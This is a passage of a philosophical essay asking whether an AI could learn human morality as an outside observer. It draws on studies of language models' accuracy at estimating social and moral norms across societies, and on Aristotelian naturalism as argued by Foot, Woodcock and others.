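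The advantage over individuals also shrank. On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the local average than 46 per cent of respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82 per cent. In one society, GPT-5.4 came closer than only 2 per cent.

Eriksson and colleagues also had survey results from about twenty years earlier for 26 of the societies, and asked the models to estimate the ratings from that time. Guessing that people had become more permissive about every scenario would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Three of the four models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65 per cent of the time.

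These weaknesses matter more to an outsider than the high American scores do, because a natural history of human beings has to separate what people everywhere expect of one another from what people in one country expect this decade. An observer that underestimates how much societies differ may mistake a local custom for a human norm, just as a naturalist who knew only Idaho's wolves might mistake their habits for those of all wolves.

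Similar problems appear with more serious values. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. Rai and colleagues gave their 450 offences to six models, which predicted more frequent punishment of offenders than the American respondents did. The models were also less accurate at predicting what respondents thought onlookers should do than what they thought onlookers would do.

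Newer models may well do better on all these tests. Eriksson and colleagues were already using some to help write their paper.

### What a high score measures

A model did well in the American test if its answers were close to the average human judgment (blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms*, 2025). Suppose the same survey had been run in Charleston in 1850, with white residents rating how appropriate it is to teach a slave to read, which South Carolina had made a crime in 1834. A model would have needed to give a very low rating to score well. It would then know what white people in Charleston thought, but the rating would be no evidence that teaching slaves to read was wrong.

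For some norms the difference hardly matters. If nearly everyone in a country thinks that people should whisper in cinemas, there is little more to find out about whether they should, and predicting the verdict amounts to knowing the norm. Etiquette is like this, and most of the 555 scenarios concern it. The scores therefore support the claim that an AI can learn human manners, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can learn justice.

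Even close agreement about a moral question can hide disagreement about why. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Five language models, all at least a year old, then did the same.

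When the doctor reported the fraud, people in the smaller group rated his character 1.23 points higher on average, and every model also rated it higher. Those people didn't rate his wish to help others any higher, but every model did, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. They also rated him as more hostile towards colleagues when he reported, and no model's hostility rating rose as much as theirs.

The models may have been right about the doctor, since he is fictional and the human raters may have been too suspicious. But the result matters for Hursthouse's theory, which judges people partly by their reasons for acting. An AI that correctly predicts whom people will call honest might still have a different idea of honesty than they do. An interviewer could test for this by changing the story, for instance by having the doctor report the fraud a week after losing a promotion to a colleague.

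### Is an AI trained on human writing an outsider?

A language model learns about people mostly from what people have written, a kind of source von Frisch didn't have when he studied bees. It learns to continue sentences in which people promise, thank, blame and make excuses. Its developers then correct it. Laukkonen and colleagues describe several ways of doing this, such as having people rank the model's answers, having the model criticise its own answers against written principles, and training it to have traits such as curiosity and honesty. This is more like an upbringing than fieldwork. Such an AI is still an outsider in that it isn't alive and belongs to no species, but it is much less of an outsider in its ethical outlook.

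An AI observer may even have picked up the outlook of a particular country. When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. The fourth gave answers closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. These default answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models seem to have defaulted to their own version of American views.

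The comparison with a field naturalist is much weaker if the AI already shares much of our outlook. The outsider argument requires evidence that an inquirer could learn human norms by studying people as naturalists study wolves. A model that predicts what Americans think of crying on a bus has learned to do so largely from what people have written about crying, buses and embarrassment. Its success shows that human writing contains a lot of information about norms, which few people doubted.

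The AI's agreement with us is also weaker evidence that we are right. If a biologist from another planet had never read our writing and concluded from her own studies that people should keep their promises, that would be some evidence for our view. An AI that has read millions of pages in favour of keeping promises may agree with us because of what it read.

One could try to restore the comparison by training an AI on records of human behaviour with the praise and blame removed, but it would be hard to know which words to cut. "Steal" would have to go, and probably "borrow" too, since borrowing something means taking it on the understanding that one will return it. Silent film might avoid this problem, but an AI trained only on that would be no better able to tell when someone is being rude than Eibl-Eibesfeldt was with his sideways lens.

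None of this is a problem if the goal is just for an AI to know human norms. A foreigner who has read widely about a country often understands it better than one who has only watched it from a distance.

### The dilemma for an observer that can reason

An AI that can reason might judge people's reasons for itself instead of predicting what they will say. Its ability to do so depends on whether all reasoners have the same standards of practical reason.

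If the standards for what counts as a reason are the same across life forms, the AI can assess "I promised" as a reason in much the way it can solve Wason's card puzzle. It will still need facts about people, but it won't need a natural history of them to work out which of those facts are reasons. If the standards differ between life forms, as Thompson allows, the AI's own sense of what counts as a reason is no guide to human reasons, and it will have to learn them as facts about people, just as it would learn how many teeth they have.

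Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, puts a similar choice to Foot's defenders by asking what their theory implies about aliens who reason as we do. They could say that the same norms bind every creature with practical reason, but he argues that their view would then become Kantian ethics with an unnecessary account of species. If so, the outsider could learn human morality, but the comparison with wolves and oak trees would play no part in how it did so.

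Foot's defenders can instead say that each rational species has norms of its own. Woodcock thinks this is their better answer and adds that the norms would probably overlap where creatures live in similar ways. Intelligent animals that raised helpless young together might well have norms like ours about looking after children.

An AI doesn't live the way humans do. In *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, Dorobantu (2024) argues that a conscious AI, if one existed, would have very different virtues from ours because it would have a different body and different needs. It might never be hungry, might understand its own workings completely, and might remember everything that had happened to it. A creature with a perfect memory could easily think that forgetting a friend's birthday was as bad as deliberately ignoring it. If it relied on its own sense of what counts as a reason, it would be badly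 wrong about how people should treat their friends, and it might feel quite sure it was right.

Unlike the AI that Dorobantu imagines, present language models learned about reasons from the writing of people who forget things, so their judgments about what excuses a forgotten birthday may be close to ours. But that writing also includes Aristotle's defense of slavery, so the reasons that come naturally to them aren't necessarily good.

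Sison and Redín would deny that a machine has practical reason. They say that it follows an algorithm and can choose the means to a goal but not the goal, so it never acts voluntarily in Aristotle's sense. They also argue that moral agency covers every part of life, while the machines of 2021 were each expert in a single field, such as chess. This second argument is weaker now that people ask the same language model about their tax returns and their marriages. The first argument may be correct, but an inquirer could perhaps understand reasons without acting on them, as Geach's observer understood cricket without caring for it. An Aristotelian would reply that ethics differs from cricket because people who don't care about justice tend to misjudge what it requires.

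An AI that accepts that human standards are special to humans, and sets out to learn them as facts, has to decide what to do with people who don't fit the pattern. Woodcock raises this difficulty with animals. Every trait now characteristic of a species first appeared in an individual unlike the others, and it would be odd to call the first meerkat that gave an alarm call defective. He thinks Foot's defenders can answer by revising the natural history to include the new trait. For people, though, an observer needs to know which novelties deserve a revision. In colonial New Jersey, the Quaker John Woolman refused to write wills that left slaves to the heirs. A swindler in the next town who thought that only fools keep their promises might have been just as unusual. Only someone who could already tell good reasons from bad ones would have known to learn from Woolman rather than the swindler.

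Woodcock's last example is Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), who believes that he is turning into a higher kind of being and that human norms no longer apply to him. Woodcock argues that Foot's defenders can't refute him by pointing to his genes, because they have denied that biology settles what a life form is like. That doesn't seem to follow. They deny that biology settles how human beings should live, but they can still say that Dolarhyde is a human being because his parents were. Thompson similarly relies on history to tell human beings from their doubles on another planet. An outsider could use a birth certificate to establish that human norms apply to someone without knowing what those norms are.

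People who build AI systems face this problem in practice. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing without imposing one idea of the good life, so they would let users and communities decide what it should aim at. This is a sensible precaution against an overconfident AI. But it leaves the AI dependent on what the community believes, and a community can be wrong, as white voters in the South were in 1905.

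The AI also can't easily find out whether all reasoners share the same standards. Suppose it concludes that people forgive forgotten promises too readily, or that parents should care no more about their own children than about anyone else's, and most people disagree. If all reasoners share the same standards, somebody has made a mistake, and it is worth arguing about who. If they don't, the disagreement may only show that the AI's standards differ from human ones. The AI could put its case to people and see whether any of them came to agree after thinking it over. Their agreement would be some evidence of shared standards, provided that the AI had persuaded them with good reasons rather than merely clever ones, and it would have to be able to tell the difference.
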